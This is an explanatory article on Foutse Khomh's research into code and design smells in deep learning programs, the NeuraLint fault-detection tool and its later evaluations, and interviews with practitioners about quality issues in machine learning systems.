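# Foutse Khomh on design smells and quality issues in machine learning software

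## What software quality means when a program learns from data

Software quality is how well a program does what its users need and how easily people can maintain it. In most software, programmers write the rules the program follows, and they look for defects by reading and testing those rules. A machine learning program gets its rules from a training procedure, which adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Such a program can run without errors and still predict badly because of its data, model structure or training settings.

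Foutse Khomh, a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, studies how programs that learn from data go wrong and how developers can find the problems before users do. He leads the Software Analytics and Technologies (SWAT) Lab and is the institution's vice-president for research and innovation, according to Polytechnique Montréal's *About Polytechnique Montreal*. *Design Smells in Deep Learning Programs* (Nikanjam and Khomh, 2021) catalogues eight poor choices in the design of neural networks, and Khomh's group built a tool, NeuraLint, to look for such problems. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with practitioners about what goes wrong in working systems.

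When Khomh received a Canada-CIFAR research chair, he explained the purpose of his research in an announcement carried in Education News Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Models "sometimes work very well in the research environment", he said, but before putting them into production developers have to make sure that no bias or other fault will make them unreliable on new data. His longer-term aim is for government agencies to certify such systems, in aeronautics for example. To get certification, a system's makers must show that they understand extremely well how it works and be able to guarantee that it is trustworthy. He thought his group's tools brought this closer, but said that "a lot remains to be done". In *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, the slides of a January 2026 talk, Khomh (2026) sorts the concerns into data health, model health and code health. His group's work on code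 came before the two studies above.

### Code smells in deep learning programs

A code smell is a pattern in source code that suggests the code will be hard to understand, change or keep free of bugs. A function that takes a dozen parameters may work, but the next programmer who changes it will probably make a mistake. Kent Beck came up with the idea while Martin Fowler was writing the first edition of his book on refactoring, the practice of restructuring code without changing what it does. Beck and Fowler describe 24 smells in the current edition, but they don't set an exact length at which a function becomes too long, because in their experience "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition".

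Counting smells across a hundred projects still requires metrics. *The Scent of Deep Learning Code* (Jebnoun, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2020), which Khomh co-wrote, used a tool called PySmell with cut-offs supplied by 101 experienced Python developers. For instance, a function smells if it has more than five parameters or more than 38 lines. In earlier tests, these cut-offs had precision above 82% and recall of 98%, so the tool misses very few smells, but up to about one in six of its warnings is false.

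The team searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for deep learning projects, which are built on neural networks with many layers, and found 285. They removed 139 tutorials, and then projects that were immature or had fewer than four releases, which left 59. They compared these with 59 conventional Python projects, drawn at random from an existing benchmark, by counting ten kinds of smell in both groups.

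Deep learning and conventional projects did not differ significantly in smells per line of code (p = 0.117). When Jebnoun and colleagues split the projects by size, small deep learning projects (up to 4,000 lines) had more smells than small conventional ones, while large deep learning projects (above 15,000 lines) had fewer than large conventional ones. After reading the code of 30 projects from each group, they suggested that smells are concentrated in the core code that prepares data and trains the model, and that this core makes up a smaller share of the code as a project grows.

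Three smells were more frequent in deep learning code, and all three are ways of packing too much into one line:

- The long ternary conditional expression chooses between two values in a single statement. Developers use it to switch between network designs or settings.
- The complex container comprehension builds a list or similar structure in one line, often a list of settings to try.
- The long lambda function is an unnamed one-line function, usually there to process data on its way into a library routine.

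The evidence is by far the strongest for the ternary expression. Its effect size was 0.73, on a scale from 0 (the two groups overlap completely) to 1 (they do not overlap at all). The effect sizes for the comprehension and the lambda function were 0.23 and 0.18, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running ten tests.

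Smells also increased from release to release. Jebnoun and colleagues attribute this to the code growing larger and more complex, and they note that conventional projects show the same tendency. They plot the trend but do not test it statistically, and the later points include fewer projects, since only 34 of the 59 had a tenth release.

To see whether smells coincide with bugs, the team identified bug fixes by searching the messages of 37,951 commits (recorded changes to the code) for words such as "fix" and "error". Of the files that developers had changed to fix a bug, 62.48% contained at least one smell, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all files contain one. Long ternary expressions, long methods, long parameter lists and complex comprehensions each appeared in between 43% and 49% of the files that had both a smell and a bug. Files with smells had more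 bug fixes than files without them, and their bugs took longer to fix. However, the comparison does not adjust for file length, and longer files have more room for both smells and bugs. One of the paper's conclusions is labelled "Code smells lead to bugs", which co-occurrence cannot establish, though the sentence that follows mentions only a possible increase in risk.

The choice of smells is a further difficulty, because all ten come from general Python programming. *Code Smells in Machine Learning Systems* (2022) objects that deep learning code may have smells of its own, in the model's architecture or the preparation of data, which such a list cannot catch. Other general-purpose checks have a similar problem. In *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects*, van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021) ran Pylint, a standard Python checker, on 74 projects. They found duplicated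 code everywhere, but also saw that Python's naming rules may not suit code that resembles mathematical notation. Researchers have since written rules specific to machine learning. In *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics*, Agh, Cimendag and Wagner (2026) studied 279 projects and found general smells 41 to 94 times as frequent as specific ones. Part of that gap comes from the method, which compared the 20 most common general smells with only 12 specific ones.

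### From maintainability to accuracy

In their 2021 catalogue, Nikanjam and Khomh define a design smell as a poor choice of network structure or configuration that is likely to lower prediction accuracy. They reason that smells have traditionally concerned how easily people can maintain or test a program, but that in machine learning, accuracy is part of what the program is for. They searched only programs that ran and produced results, so the catalogue covers flaws that make a working program perform worse than it should, rather than obvious bugs such as crashes.

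One of their examples is an orderly program of about ten lines that classifies images of handwritten digits. Its developer had chosen Adam, a popular optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers during training), and accuracy did not change between the second and tenth passes over the data. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, solved the problem. Adam works well on many tasks, so a reader could not have found the fault by judging how well the code was written.

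Large-scale evidence supports the idea that tidy code and accurate models are separate matters. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) collected 265,363 notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, from competitions on the machine learning site Kaggle. They then compared code quality with competition scores for each team's best entry, 45,443 in all. The number of general Python violations had almost no relation to the score (a rank correlation of 0.053, where 1 would be a perfect match). Violations of 34 rules specific to data science and machine learning were weakly associated with worse scores (−0.132), which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in rank. Experienced competitors scored higher, but their code had more of the flaws that Pylint marks for refactoring. The 34 rules mostly govern the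 use of software libraries, so the study does not test design smells.

### One image through a convolutional network

The catalogue focuses on convolutional networks, which developers use mainly for images. The table traces one 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit through a small invented network of this type. The third number in each size is the number of stacked grids.

| Step | Setting | Array after the step |
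|---|---|---|
| Input image | one grid of brightness values | 28 × 28 × 1 |
| Convolution | 8 filters, 3 × 3 window | 28 × 28 × 8 |
| Batch normalisation | one mean and variance per feature map | 28 × 28 × 8 |
| Activation | negative values become zero | 28 × 28 × 8 |
| Max pooling | 2 × 2 window | 14 × 14 × 8 |
| Dropout | 25% | 14 × 14 × 8 |
| Convolution and activation | 16 filters, 3 × 3 window | 14 × 14 × 16 |
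| Max pooling | 2 × 2 window | 7 × 7 × 16 |
| Flattening | grids become one list | 784 |
| Dense layer | one output per digit | 10 |

A filter is a small grid of weights, and the window size is the width and height of that grid. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. Suppose a 3×3 filter has −1, 0, 1 in every row. The sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness, and 3 on a patch whose left and middle columns are black (0) and whose right column is white (1). Sliding this filter over the whole image produces a grid of sums, called a feature map, that marks vertical edges. Developers choose the number and size of the filters, and training sets the weights.

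Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the rule for the size of the result:

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

Here i is the width of the input, k the window size, p the number of zeros added along each edge (the padding), and s the stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step. The brackets mean rounding down. With i = 28, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 1, the output is also 28 wide. Without padding it would shrink to 26.

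Batch normalisation keeps the values in a range that makes training faster and more stable. Training feeds the network a batch of images at a time. For each feature map, the layer takes all m values that the batch produces (with 32 images, 32 × 28 × 28 = 25,088 of them) and computes their mean μ and variance σ²:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ  σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

It then rescales each value and applies a scale α and a shift β, both of which the network learns:

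x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)  yᵢ = α x̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the values were 2, 2, 6 and 6, the mean and variance would both be 4, and the rescaled values would be very nearly −1, −1, 1 and 1. After training, the layer uses averages gathered across many batches, so a prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in its batch.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 window and discards the other three, which halves the width and height. This preserves the presence of an edge in an area but loses its exact position. Average pooling keeps the mean of the four values instead. At each training step, dropout then sets a new random quarter of the remaining 1,568 values to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. This reduces overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples instead of learning what they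 have in common. Dropout is off when the network makes predictions.

Each filter in the second convolution spans all eight feature maps, so it has 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weights. Because of the pooling in between, each value it produces depends on an 8 × 8 patch of the original picture, enough to respond to a curve or a corner. After the last pooling step, the image has become sixteen 7 × 7 grids. The dense layer connects each of these 784 values to all ten outputs, using 7,840 weights, and the softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9.

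In his 2026 slides, Khomh illustrates the difference between a bug and a design problem with a convolutional network that has both. The bug is that the network pairs a softmax output with an incompatible loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), one made for yes-or-no questions. The design problems are that the number of filters falls from 224 to 55 to 13 through the network and the window shrinks from 11 × 11 to 5 × 5 to 3 × 3. Both run against the usual pattern for such networks, and Khomh says they lead to low accuracy and long training times.

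### The system around the model

A trained model needs other software to feed it data and act on its output. Côté and colleagues describe a machine learning software system as one in which models are components integrated with other subsystems. Jebnoun and colleagues, citing earlier work at Google, report that perhaps 5% of the code in a mature system does the learning, while 95% is "glue" that gets data into the right form for ready-made routines.

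A bank might use the digit network to read the amounts on cheques. The data sources are the scanners in its branches and the archive of old cheques that supplied the training examples. A pipeline finds each digit, crops it and rescales it to 28 × 28 pixels. Deployment puts the trained model on a server where the bank's payment software can call it. Monitoring means checking the model's answers over time against a sample that clerks read by hand, because next year's cheques may not look like those in the archive.

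Suppose the clerks notice more misread amounts than before. This is a quality issue in the interview study's sense, a recurring problem that people meet when they build or run the system. The clerks can't tell the cause from the errors alone. It may be a design smell in the network that only began to matter when harder images came in, a branch's new scanner that produces darker pictures, or a change to the cropping code. A smell can also stay in a program for years without anyone experiencing a problem.

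Côté and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from most earlier research, which catalogued causes such as code smells and anti-patterns (common solutions that turn out badly). They illustrate it with undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Having undeclared consumers is an anti-pattern, and the unreliability that may result is the quality issue. At the bank, a fraud detection program might come to depend on the digit reader's probabilities without the team's knowledge, then start raising false alarms when the team retrains the network.

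## Eight design smells in neural-network programs and a tool that detects them

Nikanjam and Khomh compiled their catalogue of eight design smells by reviewing earlier research on network design and inspecting 659 poorly performing programs by hand. The programs used the TensorFlow or Keras libraries and came from GitHub and from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

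They then surveyed developers about the list, emailing 3,605 contributors to neural-network projects on GitHub, approaching 16 experts they knew and posting the survey on two Reddit forums. The 81 respondents read a short description of each smell and rated their agreement on a five-point scale. The last column of the table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Smell | Supposed harm | Refactoring | Agreed |
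|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expanding feature map: the number of filters stays level or falls with depth | Detail disappears as the grids shrink, and no new features make up for it | Add feature maps as the grids get smaller | 63% |
| Losing local correlation: the filter window shrinks with depth | The network misses relations between neighbouring details | Start with a small window, then keep or enlarge it | 49% |
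| Heterogeneous blocks: each stage has a single convolution, often with a large window | The network extracts simpler features and needs more computation | Use blocks of two to four similar convolutions with small windows | 64% |
| Too much down-sampling: pooling follows every convolution | Early layers throw away useful information | Pool less often, especially early on | 56% |
| Non-dominating down-sampling: average pooling | The network is worse at recognising an object that has moved or changed size | Use max pooling | 56% |
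| Useless dropout: dropout comes before pooling | Pooling hides the dropped values, so overfitting continues | Put dropout after pooling | 56% |
| Bias with batchnorm: a layer keeps its bias although batch normalisation follows | The bias weakens batch normalisation | Remove the bias | 47% |
| Non-representative statistics estimation: batch normalisation comes after dropout | Batch normalisation learns averages that are wrong once dropout is off | Put batch normalisation first | 68% |

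The reason for the advice on blocks is that two 3 × 3 filters in a row cover the same 5 × 5 patch as one 5 × 5 filter, but with 18 weights instead of 25. The extra activation between them also lets the network represent more complicated shapes.

Arithmetic also supports the most popular entry, batch normalisation after dropout. When dropout sets some values to zero, the library scales up the rest to keep the average the same. If the values average zero and have variance v, dropout at rate p raises the variance to v / (1 − p), so a rate of 50% doubles it. Batch normalisation stores the doubled variance and keeps using it when the network makes predictions with dropout off, so its outputs are only about 71% as large as they should be. One of the catalogue's example programs has this order and a 50% rate. Respondents who disagreed said the order makes little difference to a model's performance,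 which only experiments can settle.

### Dropout before pooling

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so dropping any of the others has no effect. Nikanjam and Khomh conclude that dropout does little if it comes first. Suppose a window contains 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the dropout rate is 25%. Ignoring the rescaling of the surviving values, the pooled value has these probabilities:

| Pooled value | Dropout before pooling | Dropout after pooling |
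|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 25% |

With dropout before pooling, the result is zero only if all four values drop out, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. With dropout after pooling, the probability is 25%, and this difference supports treating the first order as a design smell. But the 8 disappears equally often in both orders. Dropout before pooling usually replaces it with the next largest value, which disturbs the output less but still has an effect. The effect is close to zero when the values in a window are nearly equal, as they often are in smooth areas of an image.

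Some researchers have recommended this order. *Max-Pooling Dropout for Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats it as a way of choosing at random among a window's values, so that the largest is not always chosen. *Towards Dropout Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) adds that, for predictions, the maximum should be replaced with an average weighted by each value's probability of being chosen. For the window above, that average is about 6.7. Three survey respondents objected for a different reason. They preferred a form of dropout that removes whole feature maps, for which the order makes no difference.

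### A bias before batch normalisation

A bias is a constant b that a layer adds to every value in a feature map. It raises the mean μ by the same amount, and batch normalisation then subtracts the mean:

(xᵢ + b) − (μ + b) = xᵢ − μ

The variance does not change either, because shifting every value by the same amount keeps the distances between them the same. If the values are 2, 2, 6 and 6 and the bias is 10, they become 12, 12, 16 and 16. The mean rises from 4 to 14, the variance is still 4, and the rescaled values are −1, −1, 1 and 1 as before. The learned shift β then provides the offset that the bias would have provided.

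The bias is therefore redundant, but it does not harm accuracy. In the digit network, removing it from the first convolution would save eight numbers. Several respondents made this point, and one called the extra bias "just wasteful". Only 47% agreed that it was a smell, and a third were neutral.

Nikanjam and Khomh argue instead that the bias diminishes the effect of batch normalisation. They quote the phrase "its effect will be canceled" from the paper that introduced the technique, but "its" refers there to the bias, so the quotation supports the respondents. The mistake reappears in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which lists the smell as a form of technical debt (the future cost of shortcuts in software) and attributes lower accuracy to it.

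### Average pooling and shrinking windows

Max pooling is favored because it registers a feature wherever it appears in the window. However, 26% of respondents rejected the rule against average pooling. They said that max pooling loses nuance and that averages work better for some tasks, such as estimating a property of the whole image.

Widely used networks support their position. ResNet, a standard image network since 2015, ends with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, does the same and has no max pooling. The catalogue's example program for the smell also uses global average pooling, and a comment in the code labels it as such. The rule makes more sense for pooling between convolutions, but the catalogue does not limit it to that case.

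The rule on window sizes met the most opposition, with 27% of respondents against it. One respondent had seen a large first window followed by smaller, constant ones outperform a gradual increase. ResNet has this pattern, with a 7 × 7 window followed mostly by 3 × 3 windows. In AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, the windows shrink from 11 × 11 to 5 × 5 and then 3 × 3. Other respondents said that the rule fits only one half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

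Some respondents also defended keeping the window size constant, which the recommended refactoring allows. The rule is more reasonable as a starting point for a small image classifier than as a test for faulty designs.

### What the survey and the examples can support

Of the 81 respondents, 61 had three years' experience or less. Even if they were a random sample of developers, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so most of the differences between smells are too small to mean much. The survey also measures opinion, and the catalogue does not give the number of programs with each smell or before-and-after accuracy figures for any of the eight. *Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells* (2025) notes that very few studies in the field have confirmed the validity of the smells they propose.

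Two of the example programs are poor evidence that the smells they illustrate caused the trouble. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced NeuraLint, uses several of the same Stack Overflow posts and lists the advice other users gave. The programs that illustrate shrinking windows and the redundant bias had both crashed. Users suggested adding a missing flattening layer to the first and using smaller windows in the second. The posts behind the last three smells in the table had no accepted answer, although Nikanjam and Khomh say they used only questions that had one.

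Many respondents commented that the right design depends on the data and the task, so developers have to find it by trial and error anyway. Nikanjam and Khomh reply that knowing the common bad practices saves time and computing power during this search. Their defence is reasonable, because eight yes-or-no choices make 256 possible designs, and sensible defaults let a developer start with one. But the saving depends on the defaults being right for the task, and the survey can't show how often they are.

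### How NeuraLint checks a program

NeuraLint looks for faults without running the program. It goes through the code line by line and builds a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each layer becomes a node with its type, size and settings, and an arrow to the next layer. Other nodes hold the loss function, the optimiser and information about the data.

Each of the 23 rules is a graph transformation that matches a pattern describing a violation and changes the graph by attaching a fault code to the layer concerned. For instance, the rule against redundant activations matches a convolutional or dense layer followed by two activation steps, with no other such layer in between. A separate program, GROOVE, applies the rules until no pattern matches, and NeuraLint then converts the fault codes into warnings. The whole process takes about two seconds.

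Fourteen rules cover errors such as incompatible layers or badly chosen starting weights. The other nine concern inefficient structure, and eight of them (rules 15 to 17 and 19 to 23) match the eight smells. Some of these rules use thresholds. For example, the one on excessive pooling applies only to networks with at least ten layers and allows at most a third of the convolution and pooling layers to be pooling layers. Nikanjam and colleagues call these figures approximations, and one survey respondent had seen good networks with as many pooling layers as convolution layers.

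Khomh's example of a network with both a bug and design problems comes from this paper. A Stack Overflow user wrote the program to tell apples from oranges and complained of low accuracy. In the program's graph, the filter rule matches because 224 > 55 > 13, and the window rule matches because 11 > 5 > 3. A third rule matches the softmax output and the loss function, which is meant for yes-or-no questions.

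The third warning is harmless here because there are only two classes. If the network gives the correct fruit a probability of p, it gives the other fruit 1 − p. The yes-or-no loss is then −log p for each output, so the average is also −log p. The recommended loss gives the same value, so switching would not change the training. With three or more classes, the two losses differ.

Other users had advised the programmer to make the network smaller and change the optimiser. NeuraLint suggested neither, so the evaluation records one missed problem for this program. It also records two extra finds.

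### What counted as a correct warning

The team first planted faults in two well-known networks to make 28 test programs, and NeuraLint found all the faults. They then tried it on 34 real programs, 26 from Stack Overflow and 8 from GitHub. They chose programs with the kinds of faults that the rules cover, so the results don't show what share of all faults the tool would catch.

NeuraLint found 31 of the 44 problems that developers or earlier researchers had reported in these programs, a recall of 70.5%. It did better on Stack Overflow posts with accepted answers (20 of 26) than on GitHub projects (5 of 10), which were more complex. It also gave 33 warnings that matched no reported problem, 29 of them about design issues. Two authors checked these by hand and judged them all correct, which brought the total to 64 problems and the precision to 100%.

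This precision means that every warning pointed to a real violation of a rule, but the paper reports no retraining to test whether each violation lowered accuracy. One of the GitHub programs is a U-Net, a network that condenses an image and then rebuilds it, deliberately using fewer filters as its second half progresses. NeuraLint warned about the U-Net's filter counts, and the team counted the warning as correct. Another program comes from Keras's own collection of standard image networks, and the tool flagged its average pooling and shrinking windows.

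The paper's result tables also show roughly how often each smell occurs. Among the 34 programs, 11 had warnings about average pooling, 8 about filter counts, 8 about shrinking windows and 6 about a redundant bias. Dropout before pooling came up twice and batch normalisation after dropout once. The other two smells never appeared. The two smells that respondents agreed with most produced a single warning between them, and the disputed rule against average pooling produced the most.

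### Later tests by other researchers

NeuraLint scored much lower when other groups tested it. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four tools on 22 faulty networks, 13 with a planted fault and 9 with real faults. They counted a warning as correct only if it named something that the known fix changed. By this standard, NeuraLint had a recall of 0.22 and a precision of 0.23.

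A faulty network often has several good fixes, so the researchers looked for more by changing settings and retraining each version ten times. When they also counted these fixes as correct, NeuraLint's recall rose to 0.39 and its precision to 0.40. The best tool, DeepFD, reached a recall of 0.61. However, it has to train the network 20 times and took over four minutes on average, compared with nine seconds for NeuraLint. The difference in recall may be due to chance (p = 0.066), and the real faults came from DeepFD's own test set.

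*Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a larger test, on 109 bugs from Stack Overflow. NeuraLint found 21, the fewest of the five tools, but was by far the fastest at about three seconds. The paper's own tool found 53 in its best configuration, but the bugs were chosen to suit it. Seventeen of the bugs concerned layer properties such as window size or the number of neurons, the category closest to the design smells, and NeuraLint found four of them.

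Neither test shows whether the eight smells matter. The faults in the 22-network comparison were mostly wrong training settings, activations or loss functions, and none was one of the smells. In one case NeuraLint reported a convolution's window size as the problem, but the known fix was to change the batch size and the number of passes over the data.

Tools that only read code cannot detect some faults. *SpecDetect4ML* (2025), which detects 22 other machine learning smells, groups smells by where the evidence for them lies, and includes one group in which such tools cannot detect any. *MLScent A tool for Anti-pattern detection in ML projects* (2025) describes a similar checker that also raises false alarms, sometimes flagging efficient code because it has too little context.

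Language models may offer an alternative to fixed rules. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, gave the same 22 networks to GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Measured against the original fixes, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.39, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 for NeuraLint. It typically made five to ten suggestions per program, which helps recall, but more than half of them were wrong.

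Khomh's group has since built a broader tool, FL4Deep, which also examines the data and the computer the model will run on. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) list 19 kinds of fault that FL4Deep can detect. Several match NeuraLint's rules, such as those on redundant activations and starting weights, but the list includes none of the eight design smells.

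## What practitioners said goes wrong with models and the systems around them

NeuraLint can only find problems that someone has written a rule for. Côté and colleagues interviewed 42 practitioners about the problems they face in practice and sorted the answers into 18 quality issues in six groups.

| Group | Meaning | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluability | How well people can judge a model or dataset, especially before deployment | 4 |
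| Explainability | How well people can understand why a model made a prediction | 2 |
| Debuggability | How easily developers can find and remove bugs | 3 |
| Efficiency | How much time, computing power and memory the system needs | 3 |
| Maintainability | How easily developers can change the system | 3 |
| Reliability | Whether the system keeps working when data, data providers or pipelines let it down | 3 |

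### How the team collected the issues

In their 2022 plan, Côté and colleagues aimed for at least 50 interviews, half of them at MoovAI, a Montreal company that builds machine learning systems for clients. By February 2023 they had done 42, 14 of them at MoovAI. To find people outside MoovAI, they had expected to get about ten volunteers from question-and-answer sites, but they wrote to 44 of the most active users and nobody replied. Posts on Reddit, Slack and Discord failed too. They recruited 27 people by searching GitHub for users who gave their job as data scientist or machine learning engineer, a method that was not in the plan.

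Two researchers conducted each interview. They began by asking about the main quality issues the person had encountered with data or models, then went through each stage of the work from data collection to maintenance. Two researchers also attached a short label to every relevant passage in each transcript, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then grouped the labels into issues and the issues into the six groups. They stopped interviewing when new conversations no longer added anything.

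The team excluded people without professional experience in machine learning and those whose recordings they could not understand. That left 36 interviews in the August 2024 version of the study, although its abstract says 37.

### Accurate models that do not help the business

Most practitioners had learned to judge a model by its accuracy on test data, which are examples held back from training. Five of them said models had done well on such tests and then performed disappointingly in production. Côté and colleagues count this as an issue (1.1) even when the test examples resemble the data the system receives later, so changes in the data can't fully explain it.

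Part of the cause is that businesses rarely want accuracy for its own sake. One practitioner gave the example of a recommendation engine, where better accuracy may not raise revenue if the recommended products earn little profit. Suppose an online shop makes 1,000 recommendations with each of two models. Customers buy 100 of the products the first model recommends, at a profit of $1 each, and 60 of those the second recommends, at a profit of $3 each. The first model predicts purchases better, but it earns $100 and the second earns $180.

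The rest of the system can also cancel out an improvement to one component. Another practitioner worked on a search engine in which one component interpreted the user's query and another interpreted the items on offer. Making the first component more accurate might not improve the search results, because they also depend on the second.

Practitioners who could put a model into production judged it there by a business metric, a measure of whether the system achieves its purpose. The makers of a trading system, for example, could compare the new model's profits with the old one's. Those who could not put a model into production asked domain experts, users or managers to judge its output. One practitioner suggested training the model to maximise profit directly, but had not tried it.

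Choosing the business metric is a separate issue (1.2). A practitioner who worked on recommendations tracked how often customers returned products, on the theory that happy customers return less, but called this "just a belief". Some people keep a disappointing purchase to avoid the trouble of returning it, so a low return rate may not mean that customers are happy. Another practitioner's manager doubted that the team had chosen the right metrics, and so did not accept its evidence that the system was worth having. The interviewees offered no remedy, but Côté and colleagues recommend that developers and managers agree on a metric.

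Some teams tried to measure business metrics safely by simulating the production environment, which is difficult and error-prone (1.3). One practitioner's simulation left out a delay in the arrival of data, so in production the model had to predict further into the future than planned. Another practitioner, whose team kept improving its simulation, thought they should have moved sooner to A/B testing, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. She found A/B testing easier to set up and more accurate. Her advice is good for a shop but riskier in a hospital, where a weak model could hurt people during the test.

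### Explanations that people could not use or trust

Managers and users often want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Developers have tools that can help, but practitioners said people without technical knowledge could not interpret the tools' output (2.1). Only one of the 42 practitioners reported using such a tool in production to increase users' trust.

Practitioners did not always trust the tools themselves (2.2). One case involved Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model's average prediction for a house is $300,000. Given only that a house is large, it predicts $380,000, and given only that the house has a garden, $320,000. Given both, it predicts $420,000. Size adds $80,000 if it comes first and $100,000 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, $90,000. The garden adds $20,000 or $40,000, so its value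 is $30,000. The two values add up to $120,000, the difference between the $420,000 prediction and the average prediction.

One practitioner found that an explanation gave an input a positive value when she expected a negative one, which raised "more questions than answers". Others noticed that explanations seemed to get worse as models used more inputs. One likely reason is that ten inputs can come in 3,628,800 different orders, so tools usually estimate the average over those orders instead of calculating it in full. Côté and colleagues say the problem arises because explanations only approximate what a model does. But a surprising value can also correctly show that the model has learned a false relationship from its data, which the developer needs to know.

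Some practitioners used or recommended alternatives to explaining the model. One, who worked on a system that predicts house prices, showed users the prices of similar houses on the market so that they could judge the prediction. Another recommended showing how often the model had been right in similar cases, and acknowledged that this makes the system usable without explaining the model. Such comparisons help a buyer decide whether a price is plausible, but they would not help a regulator find out, for example, whether a lender's model relies on an applicant's sex. A practitioner whose application was regulated chose a model simple enough for people to interpret directly.

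### Bugs that nobody could reproduce

Developers usually start fixing a bug by reproducing it, which requires the same input. This can be impossible when a data source returns different values for the same record (3.1). One practitioner's recommendation system used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items such as products. The team generated new embeddings every day and overwrote the old ones, so the embeddings that had caused a bug were often gone by the time someone reported it.

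Her team began to save a temporary copy of every record the model used. Côté and colleagues point out that these copies take up a lot of space, and that bugs become impossible to reproduce once the team deletes the copies. Another practitioner tried data version control, which keeps a history of changes to data, as programmers do for code. She gave up after a few weeks because the tool took too much effort and her managers saw no value in it.

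Systems that process records one at a time, as they arrive, are also hard to debug, because developers have no other records to compare a value with and can't easily tell whether it is normal halfway through the pipeline (3.2). To get a comparison, one practitioner had to send all the data to a separate table and wait for the job to finish. None of the interviewees had a better method. Côté and colleagues suggest Dagger, a research tool from 2020 that lets developers look up a value at any step and compare it between runs.

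The most common debugging problem in the questionnaire was organisational. When another team manages the data, finding a bug may require help from that team, which has its own priorities (3.3). The interviewees had no remedy for this either. Côté and colleagues propose meetings where machine learning teams show data producers what depends on their work, rules that prioritise bugs affecting a model, and jobs that cover both the model and its data sources.

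### Slow systems and missing records

The efficiency issues are long and expensive training (4.1), slow answers (4.2) and models that need too much memory (4.3). Practitioners had standard remedies for all three. They split training across several machines, chose smaller models, and dropped inputs that contributed little to the predictions. One practitioner found that preparing the data caused most of the delay in answering, so a faster model would have made little difference. The practitioner sped up the preparation by replacing loops, which handle one value at a time, with operations that handle many values at once.

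Maintenance suffers when nobody has written down what the data mean (5.1). In one dataset, the value "none" could mean that a thing did not exist or that someone had forgotten to fill in the field. Another project had more than 50 data sources, and the team had trouble telling production-ready sources from experimental ones. One team member built a storage procedure that required colleagues to describe each dataset and estimate its quality before adding it. The team abandoned the procedure because they found it too burdensome.

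Records of how a team made a model can be missing too (5.2). One practitioner took over a model without enough information to retrain it in the same way, and had to rebuild it from scratch. Another used MLflow, a tool that automatically records the settings of each training run. This practice probably lasted because MLflow does most of the recording, whereas data version control and compulsory descriptions demanded work from people who might never benefit from it.

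The last maintenance issue concerns software libraries (5.3). Several practitioners had seen a system break in production because an automatic upgrade had installed an incompatible version of a library, or because the developers' computers had different versions from the server. The remedy is to keep each library at a set version and use the same set-up everywhere. One team left this to its cloud provider.

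### What 21 answers can rank

To see how common the issues were, the team asked other practitioners to rate how often they encountered each one, from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently). The 2022 plan was to survey at least 20 people at four of MoovAI's client companies and average their scores. Côté and colleagues instead approached MoovAI employees they had not interviewed, personal contacts, social network users and people at an event, and counted the ratings of 4 or 5.

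The 2023 and 2024 versions both report 21 respondents, but the groups differ. For example, the 2023 version has five data scientists and the 2024 version has nine. The table lists the five most common issues and the least common one in the 2024 version. The last column gives a 95% interval for the 2024 share, calculated as if the respondents were a random sample.

| Issue | Rated 4 or 5, 2023 | Rated 4 or 5, 2024 | 95% interval |
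|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a dataset's quality (1.4) | 5 of 8 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 55–95% |
| Unreliable outside data providers (6.2) | 13 of 21 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 45–83% |
| Defining a business metric (1.2) | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% |
| Simulating production (1.3) | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 (63%) | 41–81% |
| Debugging with other teams' data (3.3) | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39–78% |
| Slow answers (4.2) | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 (19%) | 8–40% |

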